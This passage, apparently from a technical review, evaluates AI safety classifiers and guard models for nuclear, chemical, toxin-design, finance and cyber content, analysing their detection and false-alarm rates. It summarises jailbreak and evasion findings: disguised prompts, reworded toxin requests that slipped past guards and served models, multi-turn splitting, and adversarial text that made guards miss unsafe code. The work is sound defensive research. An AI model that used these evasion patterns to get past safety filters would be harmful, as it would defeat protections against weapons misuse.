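The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the benign ones, so it missed 5.2% of the harmful queries. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Since all the errors were misses, these figures also reveal the make-up of the test. If $h$ is the harmful share of the prompts, then

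$$0.052\,h = 1 - 0.962 = 0.038, \qquad h \approx 0.73.$$

Nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. All three published figures would result if the set had 316 prompts, 231 of them harmful, and the classifier missed 12 of the harmful ones.

That leaves only about 85 benign prompts, too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. A classifier with a true false-positive rate of 3.5% would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 85 benign prompts. On ordinary traffic, that rate would mean wrongly flagging one conversation in 29. Anthropic took the result as a sign that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test can't distinguish a 3.5% rate from one a hundred times lower. The 94.8% figure rests on more prompts and is better supported, at least for queries like those in the test.

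Published accounts disagree about how the prompts were used. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that Anthropic used them "to train and test" the classifier. Anthropic describes them only as test cases used to validate the system, and doesn't say what the classifier was trained on, or whether it had any training examples at all. Anthropic's account is safer to rely on because the Axios sentence also conflates the indicator list with the synthetic prompts. Anthropic changed its approach after seeing the test results and then tested again, so the prompts influenced the classifier whether or not it was trained on them. A stricter test would have used prompts that played no part in the revisions.

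The NNSA also supplied both the classifier's indicators and the examples from which Anthropic generated the test prompts. If the agency had left some route to a weapon off its list, perhaps because it was too sensitive to share, the classifier might not recognize it and the test probably wouldn't include it. However, the NNSA checked the labels, which is an advantage over the chemical pipeline, where a language model did most of the checking.

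Anthropic then ran the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic and found real conversations "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic ones. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. A later step that summarizes several flagged conversations together correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This shows that the classifier worked outside the original test, but the red team's prompts were deliberately concerning, and Anthropic gives no detection or false-positive rates for real traffic.

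This kind of arrangement also depends on good relations with a government. In February, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the order covered every agency and followed a dispute over AI safeguards. The following week, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson who said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology. Anthropic could presumably keep running a classifier it already has, but updating the indicators would be harder without the people who wrote them.

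### Wrong labels, easy examples and flattering tests

A classifier trained on examples written by a language model also learns from the model's mistakes. Factual errors matter little, since a faulty procedure still looks like a procedure, but wrong labels do real damage. Sharma and colleagues had this problem with their automated attacks, which had helped the CBRN prototype. They left the attacks out of the chemical classifier's training data because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the restricted categories and made the data noisy.

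They advise other developers to check that generated attacks draw harmful answers from a helpful-only model and that benign queries stay well away from the boundary between benign and harmful. This gives cleaner labels but also removes borderline cases, which in dual-use fields often come from legitimate researchers. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future work instead use synthetic examples designed to teach the intended boundary. Those examples would need very accurate labels, which a model probably couldn't supply without a specialist's help.

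Relabeling the data with another model may not remove the errors. When Cunningham and colleagues trained their probes on graded scores from a larger classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, instead of the pipeline's yes-or-no labels, performance stayed about the same. The original labels may already have been good enough. But the larger classifier was itself a Constitutional Classifier, so it may well have learned the same mistakes from the same kind of data.

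The chemical classifier wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which are at graduate level. Sharma and colleagues conclude that judging complex technical text may take more understanding of the field than the classifier has, and they found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. These results are direct evidence of an expertise gap, though the training data may also have contributed. Nearly all the harmless chemistry categories are at the level of school, household or popular science, so the classifier had few examples showing that advanced chemistry is usually harmless.

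Ordinary users' questions are easier than GPQA's. Sharma and colleagues drew 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, and the classifiers blocked 3.4% of them, in addition to the 3.6% that the served model refused by itself. That 3.4% is still well above the 0.38% that the same classifiers added to refusals on general Claude.ai traffic. Cunningham and colleagues think that training data more representative of production traffic could help. However, privacy was one of the reasons for using synthetic data.

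Tests built with the same tools as the training data have their own problems. For the chemical classifier, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used disguises absent from training. The output classifiers did better on this set, which was meant to be harder, than on familiar attacks. One likely reason is that the disguises were new only to the input classifier, which reads the prompts. The output classifiers read the answers, and nobody had made sure that these differed from their training examples. The unfamiliar disguises also tended to garble the served model's answers, which probably made them look more suspicious. The test also covered only ten chemical weapons questions, so its range of subjects was narrow despite the many disguises.

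The grading can have the same blind spots. To decide whether an attack has succeeded, Sharma and colleagues compare the answer with a list of key points taken from a helpful-only model's answers to the same question. If that model doesn't know an important step, the list won't include it, and an answer that reveals the step gets no credit for it. They also found that these lists sometimes fail to separate general information from specific, usable instructions, the distinction the classifier is supposed to learn.

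In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used test data further removed from the training pipeline, consisting of about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attempts had never gone into training. This avoids the worst of the overlap between training and test data, although the marking still relied on language models. They also counted an attack as blocked if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even after harmful text had appeared, and they acknowledge that this may make the attacks look less successful than they were. When they combined two classifiers, they chose the weighting that did best on the test set. For the combination of probe and small classifier, equal weights worked almost as well, so this choice probably made little difference to the result.

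## Benchmark tests of general and domain-trained classifiers on expert text and code

Most of the detection figures so far come from companies that tested their own classifiers. Public benchmarks test many classifiers, including open guards that a small host could download, on the same items, which allows a direct comparison of general guards with guards trained on one field. This comparison is fairly well developed for finance, medicine, law and protein design, but there is much less evidence for exploit code.

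### Finance, medicine and law

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, explain why general guards miss harmful specialist requests, using the example of a request for "methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in the assumed value of an asset to allow for risk. Someone who wants to hide high haircuts is trying to make assets look safer than they are, but a reader who doesn't know the term may see nothing wrong. The researchers trained their own 7-billion-parameter guard, also called ExpGuard, on the vocabulary of three professions, using mainly synthetic examples.

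The team collected terms from Wikipedia's pages on finance, medicine and law, and used the database Wikidata to remove people, organizations and countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o then discarded terms with little connection to any harm, and three annotators voted on the rest, leaving 2,646 terms. GPT-4o read the abstract of each term's Wikipedia article and wrote harmful prompts about the term. The harmless prompts are questions generated from Wikipedia documents. The team used Mistral-7B-Instruct, an older and much smaller model, to write harmful answers because newer models refuse more often. Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 wrote refusals.

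Three large models from different companies then sorted every item into one of 13 kinds of harm or marked it harmless. The team kept an item only if at least two of the three chose the same category and the result matched the kind of item it had requested. The finished training set combines 19,907 specialist items with 36,746 general ones, and the test set has 2,275 further items. These are some of the F1 scores on the test set, out of 100:

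| Classifier | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 7 billion | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 7 billion | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 17.3 | 9.3 |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | not given | 14.1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | not given | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | not given | 0.3 | 0.6 |

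On responses, ExpGuard scores 5.5 points above NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard and 15.3 points above WildGuard, an open guard from the Allen Institute for AI. Choi and colleagues emphasize the lead over WildGuard, though Aegis-Guard is the stronger rival.

The scores near zero probably reflect gaps in the tools' policies more than a lack of expertise. A tool whose policy has no category for misleading investors will let such a request through, regardless of how well its model handles finance. On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, which covers more ordinary abuse, the OpenAI Moderation API scores 79.0 and ShieldGemma 79.2. The low scores are still a serious failure for a host, but a better policy might fix part of the problem without a better model.

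The team retrained ExpGuard without the specialist items to measure how much they contributed. The score on prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about WildGuard's level, so the specialist items account for most of the lead on prompts. The score on responses fell only from 92.7 to 92.0, still well above Aegis-Guard. The specialist items therefore don't explain the lead on responses, and leaving out either of the two general data sources lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

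The way the team produced the answers may explain this. Mistral wrote the compliant answers and Gemma wrote the refusals. If the test set has the same mixture, a guard could get much of its score by distinguishing compliance from refusal, or even Mistral's style from Gemma's, without knowing anything about finance. The responses were also probably easier to judge than the prompts. On the finance items, agreement between the labelling models and human checkers was 0.98 for responses and 0.89 for prompts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

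Those human checkers were several of the paper's authors, who had worked in banking. They checked only the finance items, which make up 42% of the test. Language models alone produced the medical and legal labels, but Choi and colleagues argue that the high agreement in finance makes these labels trustworthy too. This may be right for many items, but some of the labels look debatable even in finance. One of the paper's sample prompts, labelled harmful, is a request for a way to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds. According to the explanation printed with it, this "isn't always illegal", so a guard that allows the prompt hasn't clearly missed a danger.

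A further experiment helps to distinguish misses caused by a lack of expertise from those caused by disguise. The team used known jailbreak methods to disguise 480 specialist prompts from the test. Some general guards, including Llama Guard 3, caught *more* of the disguised prompts than of the plain ones. Choi and colleagues suspect that these guards hadn't understood the plain prompts and were reacting to the odd form of the disguised ones. If so, they missed the plain prompts because they lacked expertise. ExpGuard was at first only marginally better than WildGuard on the disguised prompts. After the team added 270 disguised specialist prompts to its training data, it did much better than every other guard.

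It is unclear how well the method would transfer from fraud and bad medical advice to weapons. A public encyclopedia supplies the everyday vocabulary of a profession, but for a weapons-relevant field it would probably leave out some of the most important terms.

### Requests to design toxins

Protein design is closer to the hazards that providers worry about most. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPIKE-Bench, a benchmark built from 631 known toxins in UniProt, a public protein database. Each prompt describes what a toxin does and requests a protein sequence with that function. Of the 32 language models tested, 20 refused fewer than 5% of the prompts. A host serving one of those 20 would depend almost entirely on a separate filter to block such requests.

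The team's own filter, BioSafe-Guard, reads only the prompt and has just 340 million parameters. It starts from BioLinkBERT, an encoder, which is a model that turns a text into numbers instead of continuing it. BioLinkBERT had already learned from a large collection of biomedical papers. Quan and colleagues trained it further on 300 requests for toxins and 300 requests for harmless proteins, none of which appear in the test. For a prompt $p$, the encoder produces a list of numbers $h_p$, and a final layer converts the list into a risk score:

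$$\hat r(p) = \sigma(W^\top h_p + b).$$

Again, $\sigma$ maps a raw score to a value between 0 and 1, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. The filter blocks the prompt if the score is above 0.5. The exact threshold hardly matters on this kind of data, because only 6 of the 600 training prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.9 when the team held them out in turn.

For comparison, the team trained BERT-large on the same 600 prompts. It has the same number of parameters as BioLinkBERT but was pretrained only on general text. The table shows results with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the served model. The last column gives Gemini's score, with the filter in place, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam.

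| Filter | Toxin requests refused | Harmless protein requests refused | Biology exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 1.8% | 94.0 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 28.2% | 9.3% | 94.0 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 85.1% | 11.3% | 94.0 |
| BERT-large, 340 million | 97.5% | 0.7% | 55.5 |
| BioSafe-Guard, 340 million | 98.9% | 1.0% | 93.2 |

BioSafe-Guard caught more toxin requests than Llama Guard 3, which has more than twenty times as many parameters, and wrongly blocked less than a tenth as many harmless ones. Llama Guard's figure was about 84% with the other two served models that the team tested in detail. The comparison favors BioSafe-Guard because, unlike Llama Guard, it had trained on prompts much like those in the test. Still, the result shows that 600 examples can be enough to make a very small model useful on a narrow, well-defined task.

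The wording of a guard's instructions matters too. ShieldGemma caught 50.9% of the toxin requests with a generic policy on dangerous content. In the full system, whose policy specifically described the biological domain, the refusal rate was 25% to 28%, depending on the served model. More specific instructions evidently don't make up for missing knowledge, and here they may have made the results worse.

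### A filter that blocks the biology exam

On the two protein-design tests, BERT-large looks almost as good as BioSafe-Guard. Its false-alarm rate is even slightly lower. Yet with BERT-large in front of it, Gemini's exam score drops from 94.0 to 55.5. A blocked question earns no marks, so the filter must have blocked about two-fifths of the questions that Gemini would have answered correctly:

$$\frac{94.0 - 55.5}{94.0} \approx 0.41.$$

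The fraction is the same for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, whose score fell from 82.4 to 48.5.

The harmless test prompts couldn't reveal this fault because all 300 were requests to design a protein, as were all the harmless training prompts. The test therefore showed only that BERT-large worked on the kind of text it had trained on. It had learned to separate one kind of protein request from another, but not how to classify a question about a different topic, such as photosynthesis.

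XSTest, a broader set of safe prompts that contain alarming words, didn't reveal the fault either. Quan and colleagues found that the refusal rate with BERT-large stayed at 0.4%, the same as without a filter. The fault appeared only on ordinary biology, which is much closer to a toxin request than everyday conversation is, but not as close as a harmless protein design. A developer who tests only the nearest and farthest harmless text can miss it. Anthropic's chemical classifier had a related weakness, raising far more false alarms on graduate-level chemistry than on easier exam questions.

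BioLinkBERT's pretraining on biomedical text evidently prevented most of this, since the model was trained on the same 600 prompts and lost only 0.8 points on the exam. Domain knowledge can therefore reduce false alarms even when it barely changes the number of hazardous prompts caught. A smaller developer without a biomedical encoder might get some of the same benefit by adding ordinary biology questions to the harmless half of the training set, though Quan and colleagues don't report trying this.

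The 1.0% false-alarm rate comes from 3 of 300 harmless prompts, so the true rate could be nearly 3%. The team also excluded harmless prompts that mentioned toxins, pathogens or virulence factors (the properties that help a microbe cause disease). This keeps the labels reliable, but it removes the kind of requests that a laboratory working on antivenoms or vaccines would send. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would treat the legitimate users most likely to trigger it.

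BioSafe-Guard's few errors fall in this same area. The seven toxin requests it missed were for proteins with established uses in medicine, agriculture or basic research, and their prompts read like ordinary requests for a drug or an enzyme. The three harmless proteins it blocked also have research uses, but come from sources such as tick saliva and disease-causing bacteria. Quan and colleagues conclude that any filter that reads only a single prompt will have trouble with such borderline cases. A larger filter might well contain more information about each protein, but it still couldn't tell from the prompt who was asking.

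To test how much the filters depend on familiar vocabulary, the team had a language model reword 50 of the toxin requests in four ways. BioSafe-Guard, the biomedical encoder, caught between 80% and 96% of the requests in each version. BERT-base, a smaller general encoder, caught between 54% and 98%. Llama Guard 3 never caught more than 52%, and ShieldGemma caught none. BioSafe-Guard's advantage was largest when the rewording removed the usual technical terms, which suggests that it had learned more about the subject than a list of suspicious words. With only 50 prompts per version, an observed rate of 80% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 67% to 89%.

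Some served models relied on the same vocabulary. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the original prompts, but 52% of the prompts in one reworded version led to a sequence that the team's screening tools flagged. Claude Opus 4.6 produced no flagged sequences for any version. A host may still need a filter even if its model has a high refusal rate on a standard test.

Quan and colleagues also spread the request over four turns in 90 test conversations. BioSafe-Guard, which judges each turn separately, had flagged 51.1% of the conversations after the first turn and 97.8% by the third. This is reassuring about simple forms of splitting, but the pieces all arrived in one conversation, and most conversations eventually included a turn that was suspicious on its own.

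### When the answer is a string of letters

BioSafe-Guard does not process the served model's output. In SPIKE-Bench, the prompt instructs the model to answer with only a protein sequence, so an output classifier would have to judge a bare string of letters.

Quan and colleagues judged the answers with computational tools instead of a language model. Let $c_i = 1$ if the served model complied with prompt $i$, $b_i = 1$ if the sequence resembles a natural protein, and $x_i = 1$ if a toxicity predictor flags it. Otherwise, each of these is 0. With $N$ prompts, the functional harmfulness rate is

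$$\text{FHR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, b_i\, x_i.$$

An answer counts only if it passes all three checks. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest pass rate of the 32 models, with 320 of its 631 answers passing (50.7%). With BioSafe-Guard in front of the models, none had a pass rate above 0.5%.

The team then gave all 631 Gemini answers to five language models and asked each model to judge whether an answer was a real biosecurity threat. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, but it identified only 56 of the 320 toxin-like sequences that had passed all three checks, or 17.5%. GPT-4o identified four, GLM-3-Turbo one, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 none. DeepSeek also wrongly flagged 49 of the other 311 answers, a false-positive rate of about 16%. Because the two rates are so close, DeepSeek did little better than chance.

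These judges were already large general-purpose models, so a larger text classifier of the same kind is unlikely to solve the problem. The toxicity predictor, by contrast, is a simple model that uses only the proportions of amino acids in a protein. It recognized 93.2% of the 631 known toxins and wrongly flagged only 2.7% of 300 harmless proteins. However, it also flagged 57% of random strings with the same amino acid frequencies as real toxins, so it needs to be used with the check for natural resemblance, which removed nearly all of those flagged strings.

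The 17.5% figure calls for some caution. The reference labels are predictions, and nobody made the proteins to test whether they were toxic. Asking whether a sequence was a genuine threat also set a high bar. When asked only about toxicity, GPT-5.2 called 76.6% of the flagged sequences toxic, but it called none of them a genuine threat. A judge could reasonably doubt that one short venom-like protein threatens public safety. Quan and colleagues reply that the judges' toxicity answers are also misleading, because most judges said yes to nearly everything.

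Providers would do better to classify such an answer together with the request. BioSafe-Guard's results show that the request is much more informative than the protein sequence, so an exchange classifier, which reads both, has a much easier task. Quan and colleagues consider that biological analysis of outputs takes too much computation for real-time use. A cascade could reduce the computation by running the biological tools only on answers that contain a long protein sequence, but the team didn't test one.

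### Tests on code and cybersecurity

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 guards across eight domains, two of which concern software. A program collected over 150 policy documents from companies, governments and professional bodies, and GPT-4o extracted more than 1,000 rules from them. Models with little or no safety training then wrote texts that broke these rules. Further prompting produced harmless counterparts on the same subjects, so about half of the items are unsafe.

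The "cyber" domain covers malware, phishing, attacks and the exploitation of software flaws. The "code" domain covers biased implementations and insecure programming, such as a login page with a careless security hole. Despite its name, the "code" domain is further from exploit code than the "cyber" domain is, because it covers programs that could be exploited rather than the exploits themselves.

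| Guard | Cyber: F1 | Cyber: recall | Code: F1 | Code: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Judge 2 | 89.1 | 90.1 | 56.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 51.0 | 36.0 |
| Granite Guardian, 5 billion parameters | 87.7 | 89.5 | 64.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o used as a guard | 83.9 | 90.2 | 49.0 | 33.1 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 81.6 | 69.8 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 51.8 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
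| Azure filter | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The best guards do fairly well on the cyber items, even though none of them was trained only for cybersecurity. Kang and colleagues' main table doesn't give false-positive rates, but they follow roughly from the other figures. With F1 written as $F$ and recall as $R$, precision is

$$P = \frac{F R}{2R - F},$$

and on a test that is half harmful, the false-positive rate is $R(1-P)/P$. For MD-Judge 2 on the cyber items, this gives a precision of about 88% and a false-positive rate of about 12%. The harmless items are deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. Even so, security professionals write difficult harmless text all day.

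On the code items, the highest F1 of any of the 19 guards is 64.0. A filter that flagged every item would score 66.7, with 100% recall and 50% precision. A guard that scores lower than this can still be useful. When Granite Guardian flags a code item, it is right roughly 86% of the time, though it misses half of the unsafe ones. F1 on balanced data rewards indiscriminate flagging that no provider would tolerate, so the ranking alone is a poor guide to which guard to use.

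The same arithmetic casts doubt on Kang and colleagues' finding that smaller guards sometimes outperform larger ones. They cite Llama Guard 3, whose 1-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 50.0 on code, against 13.8 for the 8-billion version. But flipping a coin on balanced data also gives an F1 of about 50. The smaller version's implied false-positive rate on code is around 56%, so it flagged harmless items about as often as harmful ones. The larger version leads by almost 30 points on the cyber items, where it clearly recognizes some harmful content.

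Context helped most guards. After Kang and colleagues excluded five guards with very low scores, 12 of the remaining 14 did better on conversations than on single statements or requests in the code domain, and 13 did in the cyber domain. This further supports classifiers that read a prompt and answer together. The researchers also added adversarial text to unsafe code items that the five strongest guards had all caught. Granite Guardian then missed 99% of these items, and WildGuard, the most robust of the five, missed 21%.

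*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a specialist guard does better on cybersecurity than a general one. In its system, RouteGuard, a router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist guards, or to none if the conversation looks harmless. Each specialist is fine-tuned and has 0.6 billion parameters. The cybersecurity specialist had an average F1 of 83.7 across its categories. A general guard of the same size, fine-tuned on all the categories at once, scored 80.6, and one with 8 billion parameters scored 81.4. Making the specialist larger did not improve its score.

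These gains are in identifying the kind of harm. On the simpler task of deciding whether to block at all, RouteGuard with its largest router was right 89.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for an 8-billion-parameter general guard. With its smallest router, it was slightly worse than a general guard of the same size, at 86.3% against 87.4%. A specialist could still be useful to a provider that handles cyber misuse differently from other harms, but these results don't show that it would catch much more harmful content.

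The system also did much worse on unfamiliar sources. Its F1 on unsafe items fell from 91.5 to 66.3 when Mo and colleagues tested it on two datasets left out of training. A general guard fine-tuned from Llama Guard 3 did about as well on these, at 66.1, though RouteGuard remained better at naming the category.

RouteGuard's 32,460 items all come from nine existing safety datasets, mostly collections of harmful requests, chatbot conversations and records of what AI agents did. None of the nine is a test of exploit code. The items were still hard to label. Three large models agreed on both the verdict and the categories for only 62% of them, and human annotators settled the rest.

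### The missing test for exploit code

*A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) comes closer to malicious code, but it contains requests rather than code and does not test any classifier. It argues that existing benchmarks mix requests for working malicious software with requests for security knowledge. Five language models sorted 1,554 prompts into these two groups by majority vote. The distinction matters for classifiers because someone who receives a working tool needs much less skill than someone who receives an explanation.

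*Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 on ordinary-looking developer prompts paired with malicious code that language models had written in response. The programs are normal except that they contain links to scam websites. A classifier has to know or check the address to recognize the danger, which is a different skill from recognizing that a program exploits a flaw. The test set also has no legitimate code, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

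A good public test of classifiers on exploit code therefore seems to be missing. It would need working exploits alongside legitimate security code of similar complexity, such as the harmless demonstrations that researchers write to prove that a flaw exists. Security specialists would have to check the labels, ideally after running the programs. Some items would have to state the code's purpose and authorization and others leave them out, because the code alone often doesn't reveal them. Without matched items, a high score on cyber content may mean only that a classifier recognizes words such as "malware" and "phishing". Providers run cyber filters on live traffic, but the results have different problems and can't replace a controlled test.

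### Answers from weaker models

Hardly any of these benchmarks test a small classifier on a frontier model's answers. In ExpGuard's test, a guard with 7 billion parameters classifies answers from a model of the same size, so there may be little expertise gap to measure. Kang and colleagues used uncensored models, which are not usually the most capable, and Mo and colleagues took their items from collections dating back as far as 2023. BioSafe-Guard does not take answers as input. The clearest exception is Quan and colleagues' set of 631 answers from Gemini 3 Flash, a recent model at the time of their study, but those answers are amino acid sequences rather than detailed expert prose that a novice could follow.

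The direction of this bias in the scores is unclear, because a stronger model might write fuller explanations, which are easier to recognize, or terser and more specialized ones. The small experiment by Ball and colleagues with Llama Guard suggests, though not conclusively, that larger models' answers are harder to detect.

The shortage exists because independent researchers, like small hosts, rarely have a strong helpful-only model to write the hazardous answers. Even if they had one, publishing the results would be risky. Quan and colleagues, for example, released none of the sequences that passed their screening, and they review each request for the prompts individually.

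## Experiments on classifier size, reasoning and cost

Open guards from different developers differ in training data, policies and thresholds as well as size, so comparing them can't show whether size matters. In more controlled tests, Sharma and colleagues varied the size, amount of training data and augmentation of their chemical weapons classifiers one at a time.

### Size, data and augmentation

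To test the effect of size, the team trained classifiers from five models of different sizes in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet series, using the same training settings and amount of data. Recall at a fixed limit on false positives rose consistently with size. Larger input classifiers also lost less recall when the jailbreaks used disguises absent from training.

This is the most direct evidence that size matters, but it is weaker evidence about expertise. The test items were jailbreak attempts built around ten chemical weapons questions, so a larger classifier may have done better by recognizing more disguised requests, without knowing more chemistry. Larger classifiers also generally raise fewer false alarms on chemistry exam questions, which comes closer to measuring expertise because those questions aren't disguised. However, Sharma and colleagues compared false alarms at thresholds where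 every classifier caught only 20% of the attacks, far fewer than a provider would want to catch. The trend could differ at lower thresholds, which would catch more attacks.

The team also trained classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku with subsets of the training set, and recall improved substantially as the subsets grew. In a test that used a quarter of the training text, adding more kinds of augmentation, such as translation and paraphrasing, generally raised recall too.

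These results matter to a host with a small budget because a larger classifier costs more on every request, whereas extra synthetic data costs money only when the host generates it and trains on it. The team didn't test how much extra data would make up for a given reduction in classifier size.

### A smaller model guarding a larger one

Sharma and colleagues also tested the arrangement most providers need, with classifiers built on Claude 3.5 Haiku guarding the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their automated test, the classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%. An attempt counted as successful if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in a helpful-only model's answer and at least two distinct harmful topics. The 86% is high partly because the team had discarded attempts that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model.

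The 0.38-point rise in refusals on Claude.ai traffic amounts to 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the test. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 0.6 points.

The 23.7% increase in running cost is an estimate based on Anthropic's prices per token and the average length of 1,000 exchanges. The average input had about 19,300 tokens and the average answer about 600, so the input classifier processed roughly 97% of the tokens. The increase would be different for a host whose users send short prompts and receive long answers.

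The same test included three larger classifiers with no special training, each a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with written instructions to look for chemical weapons content. The first received only the instructions, the second also had to reason in writing before giving its verdict (chain of thought), and the third received 32 examples from the training set. All three let more attacks through than the Haiku classifiers, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more to run.

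In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues added more and more examples to Sonnet's instructions. This generally improved its recall but made the instructions longer, and Sonnet still didn't match the smaller trained classifiers. Training evidently made up for the difference in size, at least between these two models. Given the results of the size test, a Sonnet classifier with the same training would probably have done better still. The team also wrote Sonnet's instructions while testing it against their own trained classifiers, and another team might have written better ones.

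Haiku and Sonnet are both capable general models from the same developer, so the expertise gap between them may be small. The result is less informative about a 1-billion-parameter guard that screens a frontier model.

### Why some larger guards do no better

Experiments with open guards often show no benefit from size. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, tested guards on harmful tasks for computer-use agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and browse the web. The benchmark has 2,653 tasks, including stealing data and setting up long-term unauthorized access to a system. Each task consists of steps that look legitimate individually but cause harm together. The guards read the task descriptions, starting with the first step and adding one step at a time. These are the shares that they flagged:

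| Guard | Parameters | First step only | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 2.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 1.4% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 0.9% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 4.1% | 22.0% | 27.0% |

The three versions of Alibaba's guard, Qwen3Guard, did almost equally badly on the full descriptions, although the largest has more than 13 times as many parameters as the smallest. Feng and colleagues conclude that the guards are limited by the kinds of text they were trained on, not by their capacity.

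This is consistent with the Anthropic result. A larger model can learn finer distinctions from its training examples and has more knowledge from its earlier training on general text, but the examples determine which texts it treats as harmful. Sharma and colleagues trained and tested every classifier on chemical weapons content, so the larger ones had relevant examples to learn from. If Qwen3Guard's training included few tasks that become harmful only in combination, a larger version would have had few examples from which to learn to recognize them.

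The guards in AgentHazard also never saw the agent's commands or the results. In some tasks the harmful instructions are hidden in a file that the agent opens later, so a guard of any size would be unable to recognize them. Another difference is that AgentHazard includes no harmless tasks, so Feng and colleagues couldn't compare the guards at the same false-positive rate. The larger versions might look better in such a comparison if they raise fewer false alarms.

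Retraining all three sizes on multi-step tasks and comparing them at matched false-positive rates would be a good test of the explanation. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a partial version of this test on other content, with the guard's size held constant. The team compared an unmodified guard with two fine-tuned copies on 105 requests that the served model had answered, setting each guard's threshold to produce chosen false-positive rates on WildChat. At a rate of 0.1%, the unmodified guard caught almost none of the requests, while the fine-tuned copies caught 47% and 60%. At 10%, the unmodified guard caught 68% and the copies 98% and 97%. Fine-tuning therefore greatly improved detection without making the guard larger, although 105 requests is a small test.

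*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging the reasoning and answers of reasoning models, found that within a family of guards, versions built on larger models consistently detected more. But YuFeng-XGuard outperformed Qwen3Guard even though both have 8 billion parameters and start from the same underlying model. *TRACE* suggests that a larger training set may explain the difference.

Some comparisons favour the smaller version of a guard. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), ShieldGemma scored 62.4% with 2 billion parameters and 54.7% with 9 billion, and Llama Guard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion and 48.4% with 8 billion. These figures aren't good evidence that small guards recognize more harmful content, because the comparison didn't match the guards' false-positive rates. In tests by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the smaller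 Llama Guard 3 flagged 11.5% of harmless prompts and the larger one flagged 4.8%.

Differences between developers can also outweigh large differences in size. The guard in *GLiGuard* (2026), with 0.3 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 87.7 on standard tests of harmful prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best guard, which has 7 billion. In *Exstill*'s tests, Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, scored 13 to 15 points lower in English than the developer's own guard, which has 4 billion. Llama Guard 4 raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful (6.8% compared with 9.8%), so its lower score may partly reflect a higher threshold for flagging prompts.

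Most of these tests cover ordinary harmful requests, which take little specialist knowledge to recognize. A small guard can come close to its maximum useful performance on them and still lack the knowledge it would need for virology. A larger guard may lack that knowledge too. BioSafe-Guard, which had biomedical pretraining, caught more toxin requests than a general guard more than twenty times its size.

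### Filters for documents and ordinary processors

Anthropic ran into the problem of cost in a different setting when it tried to remove CBRN information from the text on which its models first learn. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, needed a classifier cheap enough to read an entire training corpus. They tried six methods, including these four:

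- A language model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, fine-tuned on labelled examples.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written constitution and no special training.
- FastText, a very cheap method that scores a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words.
- A list of dangerous names, where the score depends on how densely they occur in a document.

On a synthetic test set, Sonnet had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues used the small model for the first pass. They compared the small model alone, with Sonnet as a second step, and with the list of names.

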